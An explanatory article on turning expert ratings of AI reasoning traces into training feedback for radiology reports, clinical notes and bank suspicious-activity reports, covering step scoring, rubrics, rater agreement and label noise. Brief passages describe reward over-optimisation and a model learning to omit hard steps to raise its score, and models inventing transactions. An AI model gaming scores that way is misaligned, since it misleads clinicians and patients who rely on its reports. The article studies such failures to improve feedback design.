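# Expert ratings of AI reasoning as training feedback for high-stakes reports

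## Reports, reasoning traces and the feedback loop

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now draft documents that professionals sign and other people act on, including radiology reports, doctors' notes and banks' reports on suspicious payments. Many of these models write out intermediate reasoning before they give an answer, and specialists can check that reasoning as well as the finished document. A radiologist can mark each step as right or wrong, and a developer can use the marks to train the model further. Developers hope that this training will lead to fewer errors in the model's reports. Few studies have run this whole cycle in a working reporting service, so most of the evidence covers one part of it at a time.

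### High-stakes reports

High-stakes reporting means writing a document that someone else will act on, usually without checking the evidence behind it. One professional, the signatory, takes responsibility for the finished text, even if software wrote the draft.

A radiologist studies a scan and writes a report for the doctor who requested it. The report normally has a findings section, which describes the image, and an impression, which gives the conclusion. The two can contradict each other. *RadCoT*, a study of error detection, gives the example of a liver cyst that appears in the findings but not in the impression. A simpler and worse error is confusing left and right, which can lead a surgeon to amputate the wrong limb or remove a patient's only working kidney, according to *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies by Enhancing the Traditional Approach*.

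Such errors often come to light only because a second person looks at the same scan. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, consultants reviewed 993 urgent CT and MRI examinations that trainees had reported. They found 144 discrepancies (14.5%), 56 of them serious enough to alter the patient's care. Without a second reading, a missed finding may stay hidden until the patient gets worse. A second reading does not always resolve the question, however. *Let us talk about mistakes* recounts a 1959 study of 5,000 chest films in which Garland found a discrepancy rate of 30% between readers and 21% between repeat readings by the same reader.

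A clinical note records what happened at a visit, and the next clinician relies on it. Many clinics now use AI scribes, which listen to the conversation and draft the note. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked physicians at one Californian health system to rate 356 such drafts from their own visits. Of these drafts, 18% left something out and 11.5% contained invented material. In 19 of them (5.3%), the physicians found an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it, such as an instruction to start aspirin that was never part of the plan. Physicians had changed nothing in 14.9% of the 960 notes with editing records, so a draft can enter the record exactly as the software wrote it. Many of those notes may have needed no change, since two-thirds of the rated drafts had no faults. In *Transforming Cardiology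 with AI*, clinicians report that their own scribe once wrote the Dutch word for plant care instead of the name of a stomach drug, and they stress that whoever signs a note is responsible for it.

Banks write high-stakes reports too. The current US rule requires every bank to report suspicious transactions to the Treasury (eCFR, *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*). The bank normally has 30 days from first detecting the activity (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025, *Co-Investigator AI*). Its suspicious activity report must identify the subject and include a narrative of who did what, when, where and how. A weak narrative can cause investigators to miss a lead and expose the bank to a penalty, and a false one can put an innocent customer under suspicion. When Naik and colleagues gave raw case data to GPT-4-generation models, the models invented transactions and contacts despite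 instructions to add nothing. Checking the drafts used up the time the models had saved.

Errors in these reports are especially slow to surface because the reports are secret. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) forbids a bank to disclose a report or anything that would reveal its existence, so the customer, who could most easily point out a mistake, never sees it. Law enforcement may notice that a report is poor when trying to use it. In Mondaq's *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, a lawyer whose colleague interviewed a US tax-crime investigator writes that filings have frequently left out critical information.

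### What a reviewer sees

A reasoning trace is the intermediate text a model writes before or beside its report. Researchers also call it a chain of thought, and some systems label it a "thought" section. The model generates the trace one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, like its other text, and then draws on it when writing the report. A step is the smallest piece of a trace or report that gets its own score.

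Reviewers may see the model's reasoning in any of three forms. The raw trace is the full text as the model produced it, including false starts. A provider's summary is a shorter text that the company's software makes from the raw trace. A written rationale is a section of the report in which the model explains its conclusion. Summaries and written rationales are both called displayed rationales because they are prepared for people to read.

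An expert's score applies only to the text the expert has read. A radiologist who approves a summary has not judged what it leaves out. A written rationale may also justify a conclusion that the model reached in some other way. A trace's plausibility (how convincing it looks to a competent reader) is therefore separate from its faithfulness (how well it reflects what determined the output).

In 2026, most of the leading commercial models do not return the raw trace. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, no setting returns it. By default, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models return no reasoning text, and developers who request it get a summary written by a different model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists Anthropic as returning raw traces on request, but this contradicts the company's guide.

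According to OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models*, developers can similarly request a summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning but cannot get the raw text. In one sample response in the guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning that the developer pays for but cannot read. Vercel, which passes developers' requests on to OpenAI's models, publishes sample code that retrieves summaries from the newer GPT-6 Astra. Google's API also provides only summaries of reasoning from its Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models.

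Some other models provide raw traces. The Chinese company DeepSeek returns the chain of thought in a separate field beside the answer, according to its *Thinking Mode* documentation. OpenAI also offers gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and run. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks firms that host the model to include the raw trace by default.

A hospital that drafts its reports with one of the closed models can therefore ask its radiologists to rate a summary or a written rationale, but not the trace itself. Asking the model to copy its hidden reasoning into the report probably won't help, since Anthropic warns that its recent models may refuse. A short justification that points to features of the image is a more ordinary request. Experts who want to score raw traces need a model that supplies them, which for many services will mean running one themselves.

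### An invented example

The following case is invented. A 66-year-old smoker with a cough has a chest X-ray, and the hospital also holds a film from two years earlier. The model writes a thought section with four steps:

1. The new film is clear enough to read, and the patient is standing straight.
2. The new film shows a 14 mm nodule, a small round spot, in the upper part of the right lung.
3. The earlier film shows no nodule there.
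4. A nodule of this size in a smoker may be a cancer, so the patient needs a CT scan.

The report then gives the size and position of the nodule and recommends a CT scan.

Step 3 is wrong, because the earlier film does show the nodule, at 8 mm and partly behind a rib. The conclusion is still right, because a nodule that has grown from 8 mm to 14 mm calls for a CT scan just as a new one does. An expert who scored only the report would have no reason to lower its score.

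The same mistake could harm the next patient. Suppose this patient has a nodule that has measured 14 mm for ten years and is almost certainly a harmless scar. If the model again overlooks the nodule on the earlier film, it will report the old scar as a new nodule, and the patient will have a needless scan. If the model instead reports a nodule on an earlier film that has none, a growing cancer could look stable.

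### How scores change a model

Fine-tuning trains an already capable model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. This adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In the simplest version, the model learns to imitate the examples token by token.

In *Toward Clinically Explainable AI for Medical Diagnosis*, Zhu, Pu and colleagues (2025) began this way when they built DeepMedix-R1, a model that interprets chest X-rays and writes numbered reasoning steps. They fine-tuned a general model on about 351,500 X-ray tasks and then on 3,900 examples of step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4.1, not radiologists, wrote these examples with the correct answer in its prompt, and another model helped filter out the clearly unreasonable ones.

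Reinforcement learning works from scores, so it needs no ideal text to copy. The model writes several drafts, each draft receives a number called a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring drafts become more likely. The method that Zhu and colleagues used compares drafts of the same task with one another:

advantage = (reward of the draft − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

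A positive advantage pushes the model towards drafts of that kind, and a negative one pushes it away.

The reward can come from outcome feedback, which scores only the finished report or final answer. It can also draw on process feedback, which scores the intermediate steps. Researchers first tested process feedback on mathematics problems. To see the difference in the invented X-ray case, suppose the model writes four drafts. Draft A has four correct steps and recommends the CT scan. Draft B also recommends the scan but contains the faulty step 3. Drafts C and D miss the nodule.

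| | Reward, outcome only | Advantage | Reward, steps included | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 1 | +1.0 | 1 | +1.5 |
| Draft B | 1 | +1.0 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| Drafts C and D | 0 | −1.0 | 0 | −0.9 |

Outcome feedback alone rewards drafts A and B equally, so training reinforces draft B's misreading along with its correct advice. When the step scores halve draft B's reward, the model still learns to recommend the scan, but it receives a much larger reward for comparing the films correctly.

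DeepMedix-R1 learned mainly from outcome feedback. The largest part of its reward measured how closely the answer matched a reference, which for reports meant overlap in wording. Smaller parts rewarded using the required layout and mentioning coordinates that lay inside the image. The reward did not depend on whether the reasoning steps were true, so misreading a film would not have lowered it as long as the answer matched.

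Experts can rarely read as many drafts as reinforcement learning requires, so developers often train a reward model, a second model that predicts the score a rater would give. An outcome reward model (ORM) predicts one score for the whole draft, and a process reward model (PRM) predicts one for each step. This adds another source of error, because a reward model only approximates the experts' judgement, and the report-writing model may learn to produce drafts that score higher without being any better. Over-optimisation means training so hard on an imperfect score that the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

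### The loop from draft to new model

The cycle starts when the model drafts reports, with reasoning, for a batch of cases. Experts then score them, usually against a rubric, a written list of criteria that often carry different weights. For the invented X-ray, they might score each step on whether it is true of the films and whether it matters to the conclusion. Careful reading isn't enough to find the mistake in step 3, because only a radiologist who opens the earlier film can see it.

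A team must then combine the raters' scores. Suppose three radiologists rate the trace. Two open the earlier film and fail step 3, while the third trusts the text and passes it. A majority vote records the step as wrong. An average gives it one-third of a mark, which keeps some sign of the disagreement but gives partial credit to a false statement. Before choosing a rule, the team would want to know the inter-rater agreement, which is how much more often independent raters give the same item the same score than they would by chance.

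The developer then updates the model, either by fine-tuning it on the drafts that scored well or by reinforcement learning. Many projects with expert reviewers stop before this step. The physicians in the study by Taylor and colleagues scored draft notes so that their health system could assess the scribe before wider use. In the system that Naik and colleagues designed, investigators' comments help refine the narratives, but they don't change the model unless someone trains it on them.

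The last step is to test the new model on cases that were not used in training. A higher reward is weak evidence of improvement, because the training was designed to raise it. New expert ratings are better evidence. In a study by Zhu and colleagues, four chest X-ray physicians, in two groups, rated the reasoning for 210 samples, including the relevance and correctness of each step. They did this after training, and their ratings were not fed back into it, so the experts evaluated a model that had learned from automatic scores.

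The reviewers need testing as well. A team can plant a known mistake (a seeded error), such as a false statement about an earlier film, in an otherwise sound trace and count how many reviewers catch it. If most of them miss it, their approval of the new model's reasoning is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound, and the next round of training would use scores that don't reflect this kind of error.

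## How experts score a reasoning trace

Before experts score a trace, the team has to decide how much text each score covers, what kind of answer raters can give, and what they should look for. The same trace can rank first or last in a batch depending on those decisions.

### The unit

Experts often score a trace one sentence at a time. Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, asked a senior paediatric urologist and a junior physician to label reasoning that a small model had written about 40 real cases. They split the traces at punctuation marks into 305 segments, and the physicians judged each segment with the full case in front of them. Splitting at punctuation is easy and consistent, but one sentence can hold several claims. Step 4 of the invented X-ray case contains the claims that the nodule may be a cancer and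 that the patient needs a CT scan. A single rating could not show that a rater accepted the first claim and rejected the second.

A team can instead score each inference, the move from a set of facts to a conclusion. This suits diagnosis, where a conclusion usually rests on several findings. But someone must first work out which statements support which. In a clinical note, the natural unit may be one clinical problem with its findings and plan, and a Mayo Clinic study of note writing needed its own definitions of a step. The largest unit is the whole trace. In *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025), 11 doctors judged a question, an answer option and the reasoning for it as one item. This is quick, but a single mark doesn't show where a mistake is.

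Whether experts score individual steps or whole traces also affects how good a model looks. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports that about 90% of the steps that leading models write agree with established medical knowledge. It also describes a rheumatoid arthritis study in which a model made the right diagnosis 95% of the time, but experts found clinically incorrect steps in about 68% of its traces. The step and trace figures come from different work, but they are compatible. If every step had an independent 90% chance of being right, about 65% of ten-step traces would contain at least one error (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65).

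How a trace is divided into steps also affects its score. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, trained a small model to imitate a stronger model's medical reasoning. Its accuracy on exam questions, based on the most frequent of 64 answers, rose from 74.7% to 84.4%, but the share of steps that another model, Kimi-K2.6, marked as wrong also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%. On a 500-question subset, that share rose by 13.4 percentage points when the traces were divided by sentence and by 15.2 when they were divided into blocks of a fixed number of words.

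### The response

The simplest rating form has two labels, correct and incorrect, but medical statements often fit neither. Kohli and colleagues let their physicians choose between correct, incorrect, partially true and hedging. They then merged the last three into one class of statements that need review, because a partly true statement can still mislead by omitting or overstating a finding. Merging the labels is sensible for a safety check but risky for training, because a model that is penalized for every hedge may learn to sound certain. Jiang and colleagues allowed "uncertain" as a label and excluded those steps, about 9% of the total, from the error rate.

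Raters also need a rule for errors that carry forward. Kohli and colleagues instructed models judging mathematics to mark a step wrong if it rests on an earlier error. Their automated audit, however, can accept a step that follows properly from a false premise. Readers can use the stricter rule to see which statements to distrust, while developers can use the more lenient one to find where the reasoning first failed.

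In some schemes, raters mark only the first error. This saves time and works well in mathematics, where one wrong line usually makes the rest wrong. It misses more in medicine, where later steps can contain separate mistakes. For *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted errors in medical reasoning to test whether models could find them. The flawed traces contain 3.3 wrong steps on average, so a rater who stopped at the first would leave an average of 2.3 unmarked.

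A scale from 1 to 5 records degrees of quality. Each point needs a written description, or one radiologist will give a 3 where another gives a 4. The number alone also doesn't show which part of the trace was at fault.

A rater who chooses between two traces doesn't have to set an absolute standard. For *MedGuideX* (2026), two physicians each compared 20 pairs of responses, with the models' names hidden, the order shuffled, and the correctness of the final answer controlled for. They preferred the MedGuideX model's reasoning for completeness in 92% of comparisons and for its use of the case evidence in 85%, but for clarity in only 52%. A single question about overall quality would have hidden that difference. Preferences are also weak evidence that the preferred trace is good enough, since one trace can win even if both miss a tumour.

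A written correction carries the most information and takes the longest to produce. It gives the developer better text to train on and can expose errors in the standard. The physicians who reviewed MedPRMBench found and corrected errors in 12.2% of the reference reasoning, which was supposed to be correct. The error rate was 17.7% for explanations that experts had written and 5.3% for those that models had generated.

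### The criteria

Judging whether a reasoning step is right involves several questions. These include whether the step is factually accurate, meaning that it agrees with medical knowledge and, for a scan, with the image, and whether it is supported by this patient's evidence. One flawed trace in MedPRMBench contains an invented result for AFP, a blood marker for some tumours, and uses it in later steps, but still reaches the correct diagnosis.

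Logical validity means that the conclusion follows. A trace that explains hypertension by citing the patient's high blood pressure contains no false statement, but it explains nothing. Relevance means that a step bears on the conclusion. Severity needs its own scale because otherwise a tenfold overdose and a wrong remark about the patient's posture would each count as one incorrect step.

Kohli and colleagues built a program that searches backwards from each statement for earlier statements that support it, using a language model to judge each link. In the urology traces, it found no usable support for 38% to 46% of segments, depending on the language model. They caution that such a segment isn't necessarily false. A physician could reasonably pass it on accuracy and fail it on support, so a form with a single box for both would force an arbitrary choice.

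A detailed list of criteria may also help experts notice more errors. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) studied scientists who checked a model's answers about their own papers. The researchers identified 20 error patterns in seven categories from 68 questions and answers, then tested the list with ten more scientists. Those scientists noticed wrong and incomplete answers without help, but the list seemed to help them notice subtle fabrications and citation errors they had overlooked. This was a small interview study of answers, so it offers only indirect evidence about reasoning traces.

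### Why omissions need their own score

A rater can put a mark only on text that exists. The usual step score is

step accuracy = correct steps ÷ written steps

and a missing step appears in neither number. If the model deletes the faulty step 3 from the invented trace, its step accuracy rises from 75% to 100%, although the reader now learns nothing about the earlier film. A model trained on this score alone could learn to leave out whatever it finds difficult.

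An example from Zhu and colleagues shows how this can happen on a real X-ray, where the task was to list the tubes and findings. The reference answer has four items: a catheter in a neck vein, fluid around the lungs, an opacity in the lung, and atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung). The model's five steps describe the catheter, the fluid, low lung volumes, a heart of normal size and the absence of air around the lungs, but not the opacity or the atelectasis. Even if every sentence were true, half of the reference answer would be missing.

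Fluent writing makes such gaps harder to notice. In one urology case from Kohli and colleagues, the trace correctly mentioned the patient's enlarged scrotal veins and narrowed urinary opening, then moved smoothly to recommending reassurance and no further imaging. The physician thought it should have covered urination tests, possible surgery on the opening and follow-up imaging.

Completeness therefore needs a list of what the trace ought to contain:

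completeness = required points present ÷ required points

*MedGuideX* took its list of steps from clinicians' written reasoning and used a language model to count how many appeared in each trace. The MedGuideX model's traces contained 63% of the clinicians' main steps, and GPT-5's contained 51%. According to *Reasoning4Sciences*, leading models generally score between 70% and 80% on completeness, well below their accuracy scores. A list taken from one clinician can be unfair when another sound line of reasoning leads to the same diagnosis, so raters need to be able to accept alternatives.

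### The expert ratings of DeepMedix-R1

Zhu and colleagues combined several of these choices when they asked four physicians to rate DeepMedix-R1. For each of 210 randomly drawn test cases, the physicians read reasoning from DeepMedix-R1 and from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the general model it was built on, which was prompted to reason step by step. The physicians worked in two groups, and each group rated every case.

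The form had five measures at three levels. For each step, the physicians marked whether it was relevant to the correct answer and whether it correctly described the image. For each trace, they marked whether the reasoning was sufficient to reach the correct answer. They then compared the two traces on detailed description of the image and on overall professional quality.

| Level | Measure | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DeepMedix-R1 |
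|---|---|---|---|
| Step | Relevance | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Step | Correctness | 75.3% | 75.0% |
| Whole trace | Completeness | 77.3% | 85.9% |
| Pair of traces | Preferred for image detail | 22.9% | 77.1% |
| Pair of traces | Preferred overall | 25.8% | 74.2% |

The models tied on the step scores, and about a quarter of each model's steps were wrong. Yet the physicians preferred DeepMedix-R1 about three times as often. Its more complete reasoning may explain part of this preference. Its training may also have contributed, since the reward gave extra points for image coordinates and one of the comparisons asked about detailed descriptions of the image. The preference is not evidence that DeepMedix-R1 made fewer false statements.

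The two groups also disagreed in ways the averages don't show. The first group marked Qwen's steps correct more often than DeepMedix-R1's (76% against 70%), while the second group found the reverse (74% against 80%). On completeness, the gap between the models was 14 points in the first group's ratings and only 3 in the second's. If a developer had hired just one group, their view of what the new model did better would have depended on which group they chose.

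### MedPRMBench

MedPRMBench applies the two-box method on a much larger scale. Zheng and colleagues took questions from seven medical collections and paired each with a correct trace, taken from either an expert's explanation or a model. Language models then inserted errors of 14 kinds, such as removing a safety check, inventing a finding or narrowing the list of possible diagnoses. A program compared the two versions to find the altered steps. Each step gets a plus if it is medically correct and logically valid, and a minus otherwise. The test set has 6,500 questions, each with a correct and a flawed trace, and 113,910 labelled steps in total. Another 6,870 questions are for training.

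Eighty-six physicians from top-tier Chinese hospitals reviewed the material. One physician judged each item and, in almost every case, a different one checked the result. The checkers corrected 17.1% of the records. Three language models then voted on the physicians' corrections, and Zheng and colleagues dropped 1,600 of about 15,000 items because fewer than two of the models agreed with the physician. The vote may have removed some careless corrections, but it may also have removed cases in which the expert saw something the models missed, which would be especially valuable as feedback.

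The benchmark also grades severity, using a formula:

severity = 0.35 × share of steps affected + 0.35 × safety weight of the altered step + 0.30 × weight of the error type

This formula gives an error a higher severity score if it spreads over more steps, whether or not it would hurt the patient more. A separate rule classifies errors as minor, moderate, major or critical. Physicians did not rate the harm themselves. These levels do little to separate dangerous errors from trivial ones, since 97.3% of the flawed test traces are major or critical.

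Zheng and colleagues asked 20 models to mark the steps. Their main score averages two F1 scores, one for wrong steps and one for correct steps. Each F1 score combines the share of steps of that kind that a model finds with the share of its marks of that kind that are right. GPT-5.4 did best, with 75.4 out of 100. It caught 79% of the wrong steps but rejected about a quarter of the correct steps in the same traces. Claude Opus 4.5 caught more errors (82.5%) and rejected more correct steps (31%). Both models have successors, which may do better.

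A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, scored 86.6 after training on the benchmark's examples. It caught 75.7% of the wrong steps and raised a false alarm in 2% of the sound traces. In repeated runs without the physicians' review, the share of errors it caught fell by 6.6 percentage points, and false alarms on sound traces rose from 2.1% to 5.6%.

The trained model was weakest on omissions. It caught 97.5% of the steps with numerical errors, but 68.8% of those with a missing safety check and 53.4% of those with a missing prerequisite, such as testing kidney function before giving a contrast dye. The labelling method may partly explain this. A deleted step cannot be marked with a minus sign, and the comparison program discards any trace in which no remaining step has changed, so the mark must go on a remaining step, which can look harmless by itself. The benchmark is also a limited guide to reporting,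 because it contains planted errors in text-only exam and case questions and no radiology reports.

### What the raters know

The form that Zhu and colleagues used shows the correct answer and each model's answer beside the reasoning. Their definitions require showing the correct answer, since a rater can't judge relevance to it otherwise. Knowing the answer also helps the rater decide where to look for errors. In one of their examples, the question is whether the left lung contains a lesion. DeepMedix-R1 examines the lung region by region in five steps and finds no lesion, but the reference answer is yes. A rater who knows this will go back to the image rather than accept the orderly search, as they otherwise might.

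A rater who knows the answer may also mark down good reasoning, because a careful doctor considers diagnoses that turn out to be wrong. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, the judging model saw the answer key, and errors rose most after training in steps that proposed or weighed diagnoses (from 31.1% to 61.8%). The researchers acknowledge that the key may have exaggerated this rise. When they hid the key on 500 questions, the overall error rate still rose from 28.8% to 46.2%, so the main finding didn't depend on hindsight. A clinical expert who marked 150 steps without knowing which model had written them also found more errors after training (40.7% against 27.4%).

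Reading the finished report first creates a different problem, because a sensible conclusion can lead raters to trust the steps before it, which often contain errors. On questions the model answered correctly both before and after training, Jiang and colleagues found that the share of wrong steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. Suggested labels may also sway raters. The MedPRMBench physicians saw suggested error labels beside the traces, which saved work but may have encouraged them to agree with the labels.

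One remedy is to score each trace twice. The radiologist first compares the trace with the films and records a score, then reads the report and any later test results and scores the trace again. The first score is fairer to reasoning that was sound given the information available, and the second reflects errors that only the outcome reveals. Scoring twice takes more of the expert's time, so a team might do it only for a sample of cases.

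### Three ways to score the invented case

Suppose the model writes three traces for the 66-year-old smoker, all of which recommend a CT scan. Draft B contains the faulty step 3, which says the earlier film shows no nodule. Draft E leaves that step out and never mentions the earlier film, and its three remaining steps are correct. Draft F wrongly says in step 1 that the patient is lying down, an error that makes no difference here, but correctly reports that the nodule has grown from 8 mm to 14 mm.

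The first scheme measures the share of written steps that are correct. The second measures the share of steps that come before the first error. The third starts at 10 points and subtracts 6 for a false statement that could mislead the next doctor, 4 for a missing comparison, and 1 for a harmless slip.

| | Correct steps | Steps before first error | Points after deductions for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
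| Draft B | 75% | 50% | 4 |
| Draft E | 100% | 100% | 6 |
| Draft F | 75% | 0% | 9 |

Draft B ties for second place under the first scheme, comes second under the next and last under the third. Draft F goes from last to first. The deductions are a matter of judgement, and another radiologist might treat the missing comparison as the worse fault. The argument for penalising draft B more heavily is that it gives readers a reason not to make the comparison, whereas readers of draft E can see that it is missing. Either of the first two schemes would reward the model most for ignoring the earlier film.

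## How far experts agree and what disagreement does to the signal

Two radiologists who apply the same scheme to the same trace can still score it differently. If this happens often, a model trained on the scores learns partly from the trace and partly from who happened to rate it. A team can measure how often experts disagree by having several of them rate the same items. The level of agreement alone doesn't show whether the scores are sound, because experts can agree on a wrong score or have good reasons for different ones.

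### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items that two raters label the same way, but it overstates their agreement when one label is much more common than the other. For example, if two radiologists each rate most of the same 100 reasoning steps as sound, they will agree on many of them by chance.

| | B: correct | B: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 70 | 10 | 80 |
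| A: wrong | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 steps. But two people who each handed out 80 "correct" marks at random would agree on about 68, because both would choose "correct" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and "wrong" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Of the 30 steps that at least one radiologist marked wrong, the radiologists agreed on only 10, so the low kappa reflects a real problem.

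Kappa also depends on how common the errors are. If each radiologist had marked half of the 100 steps as wrong and they had still agreed on 80, kappa would be 0.6. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) therefore warns against comparing kappas from different studies except in broad terms.

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, with scales such as 1 to 5, and with missing ratings:

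alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

On a numerical scale, a 1 against a 5 counts as a much larger disagreement than a 4 against a 5. The same raters can have very different alphas depending on what they rate. Two radiologists who evaluated a teaching system for *MedTutor* (2026) had an alpha of 0.66 on one model's textbook summaries but only 0.05 on the quality of multiple-choice questions.

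The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items:

ICC = variance between items ÷ (variance between items + variance from raters and random error)

Researchers calculate the reliability of ratings either for a single rater or for the average of a group. The group figure is normally higher, so a reader needs to know which one a paper reports. Some versions of the calculation ignore a constant difference between raters, such as one rater always being a point stricter than the others, while other versions count it as disagreement.

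### How far experts agree

Experts agree most when they have something specific to look for. For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), specialists in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting wrote difficult tasks from their own fields, each with about 15 to 60 yes-or-no criteria. Reviewers marked 41% of the criteria as needing improvement. Two more experts in the same field then re-marked 1,127 pairs of a response and a criterion, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.912. One criterion is that the response states that breaching a fund's liquidity policy could hurt its rating, which a finance expert can check by reading the response. Such clear criteria are also attractive as a training reward, but experts can agree that a point is present without agreeing that the reasoning behind it is sound.

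Physicians agreed much less when they graded chatbots' answers for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations. Its 34 shared criteria cover broader matters, such as whether a reply asks for missing information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 grades from 186 physicians, who split on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so chance would produce about 65% agreement. That puts kappa a little below 0.4, close to the value for the two invented radiologists. OpenAI reported lower agreement, 55% to 75%, probably because it used F1 scores that give the rarer "not met" grades equal weight. Two physicians grading a Japanese adaptation, *JHealthBench-L* (2026), agreed at a similar rate, on 75.6% of 911 items (kappa 0.51).

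These studies asked experts to judge finished answers. *BrainTRACE* (Lan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to rating a reasoning trace. It divided the reading of a patient's successive brain scans into six questions, from locating the abnormality to a final synthesis, and had two neuroradiologists grade models' answers in ten tumour cases. For grades from 1 to 5, their weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.82. Their kappa on whether a step contained a critical error was 0.77.

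The experts' agreement on the final synthesis was only 0.31. This figure is imprecise because there were only ten answers per question. A drop is plausible, though, since a synthesis combines many findings that two experts may weigh differently. The high overall figures may also make the method look slightly better than it is, because one neuroradiologist rescored the answers after the team had agreed on what the rubric meant.

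### Twelve experts and 23 findings

Detailed instructions don't guarantee that experts will agree. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads many traces from AI agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) and reports why the agents fail. Twelve software engineers with experience of such agents scored 23 findings, 11 from this system and 12 from a rival one, without being told which system had produced each finding. They rated correctness, depth, quality of evidence and actionability from 1 to 5, with a written description for every point on the scale.

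Alpha across the twelve raters was 0.10, and the two systems' average scores were almost the same (4.25 and 4.22). Agreement may have been low partly because most of the findings were good, which left few differences for the raters to agree on. The average of all twelve ratings was more dependable, with an ICC of 0.60.

The Spearman–Brown formula explains how a group can be so much more reliable than its members:

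reliability of the average = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of raters and r is the reliability of one rater. With r = 0.10 and k = 12, the result is 1.2 ÷ 2.1, or about 0.57. This is close to the reported 0.60, although alpha and the ICC are different statistics and need not match. A reliability of 0.80 would take 36 such raters, but only four if each had a reliability of 0.50. Raising reliability by writing a clearer question can therefore be much cheaper than hiring more experts.

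Ratings of intelligence reports in *Better Together* follow a similar curve. The average reliability was 0.50 for two raters, 0.61 for three and 0.90 for fifteen. From the two-rater figure, the formula predicts 0.60 for three raters and 0.88 for fifteen.

Since the ratings could not separate the two systems, Manglik and colleagues judged them by what people achieved with their reports. They gave six engineers the new system's report and six others the rival's, and each engineer had 90 minutes to improve an agent that edits spreadsheets. The original agent solved 27.0% of the test tasks. Its success rate rose by 30.4 percentage points with the new system's report and by 16.2 points with the rival's, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.016). In a second experiment on harder tasks, with eight engineers per group, the difference was only 2.1 points and less certain (p = 0.053).

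The groups were small, and each system supplied only one report per experiment, so the findings may partly reflect those particular reports. The study also didn't use the ratings to train a model. Still, it makes a good case for checking ratings against outcomes when raters disagree this much. A hospital could compare radiologists' scores with later scans or biopsies, but it would have to wait much longer than 90 minutes for them.

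### What wrong labels do to training

Suppose a rater marks each step 1 for correct or 0 for wrong, and gives the opposite of the true label with probability e. A good step then receives an average label of 1 − e, and a bad step an average of e. The expected gap between them is

(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e

The gap is 1 if a rater is never wrong and 0 if the rater is wrong half the time, in which case the labels contain no information. The table also shows the gap when three raters vote and their errors are independent.

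| Error rate of each rater | Gap with one rater | Gap with a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

Agreement between raters gives a rough estimate of e, the rate at which each rater misjudges a step. If two raters' errors are independent and equally common, both are right or both are wrong with probability (1 − e)² + e², so 80% agreement implies that each is wrong about 11% of the time. This matters more when real errors are rare. If one step in ten is wrong, more than half of the steps that such a rater marks "wrong" will be good.

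In practice, raters may miss bad steps more often than they reject good ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, allow for this by replacing 1 − 2e with

J = 1 − share of good outputs marked wrong − share of bad outputs marked correct

The analysis covers reinforcement learning that compares several drafts of the same task. Under its assumptions, random errors slow learning but don't change the final result, as long as J is above zero. At zero the AI model stops improving, and below zero it gets worse. Experiments on programming tasks with deliberately corrupted test results showed the same turning point.

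Another programming experiment, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), found that training can tolerate a lot of random error. The model's best score was 0.892 when 5% of both good and bad solutions received the wrong reward, and 0.869 when 30% did. At 50%, the rewards were unrelated to correctness and the best score was 0.781, which is roughly what the model could do without useful feedback. These figures come from one or two runs per setting.

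Neither programming study used human raters, and both could generate new solutions and score them automatically. A hospital with a few hundred rated steps has far less data to average out errors. Measuring the gap between good and bad steps with the same relative precision takes about nine times as many labels at a 30% error rate as at 10%.

### Why experts disagree

Some disagreement is random, as when a radiologist overlooks a word, gets tired or hesitates between a 3 and a 4. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. In cases of atypia, a borderline finding, they agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Having the same expert rate some traces twice, weeks apart, measures this randomness. No physician in HealthBench rated anything twice, so most of the disagreement there remains unexplained.

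Averaging reduces random error but has no effect on a bias that all the raters share:

expected squared error of the average = shared bias² + (random variance ÷ number of raters)

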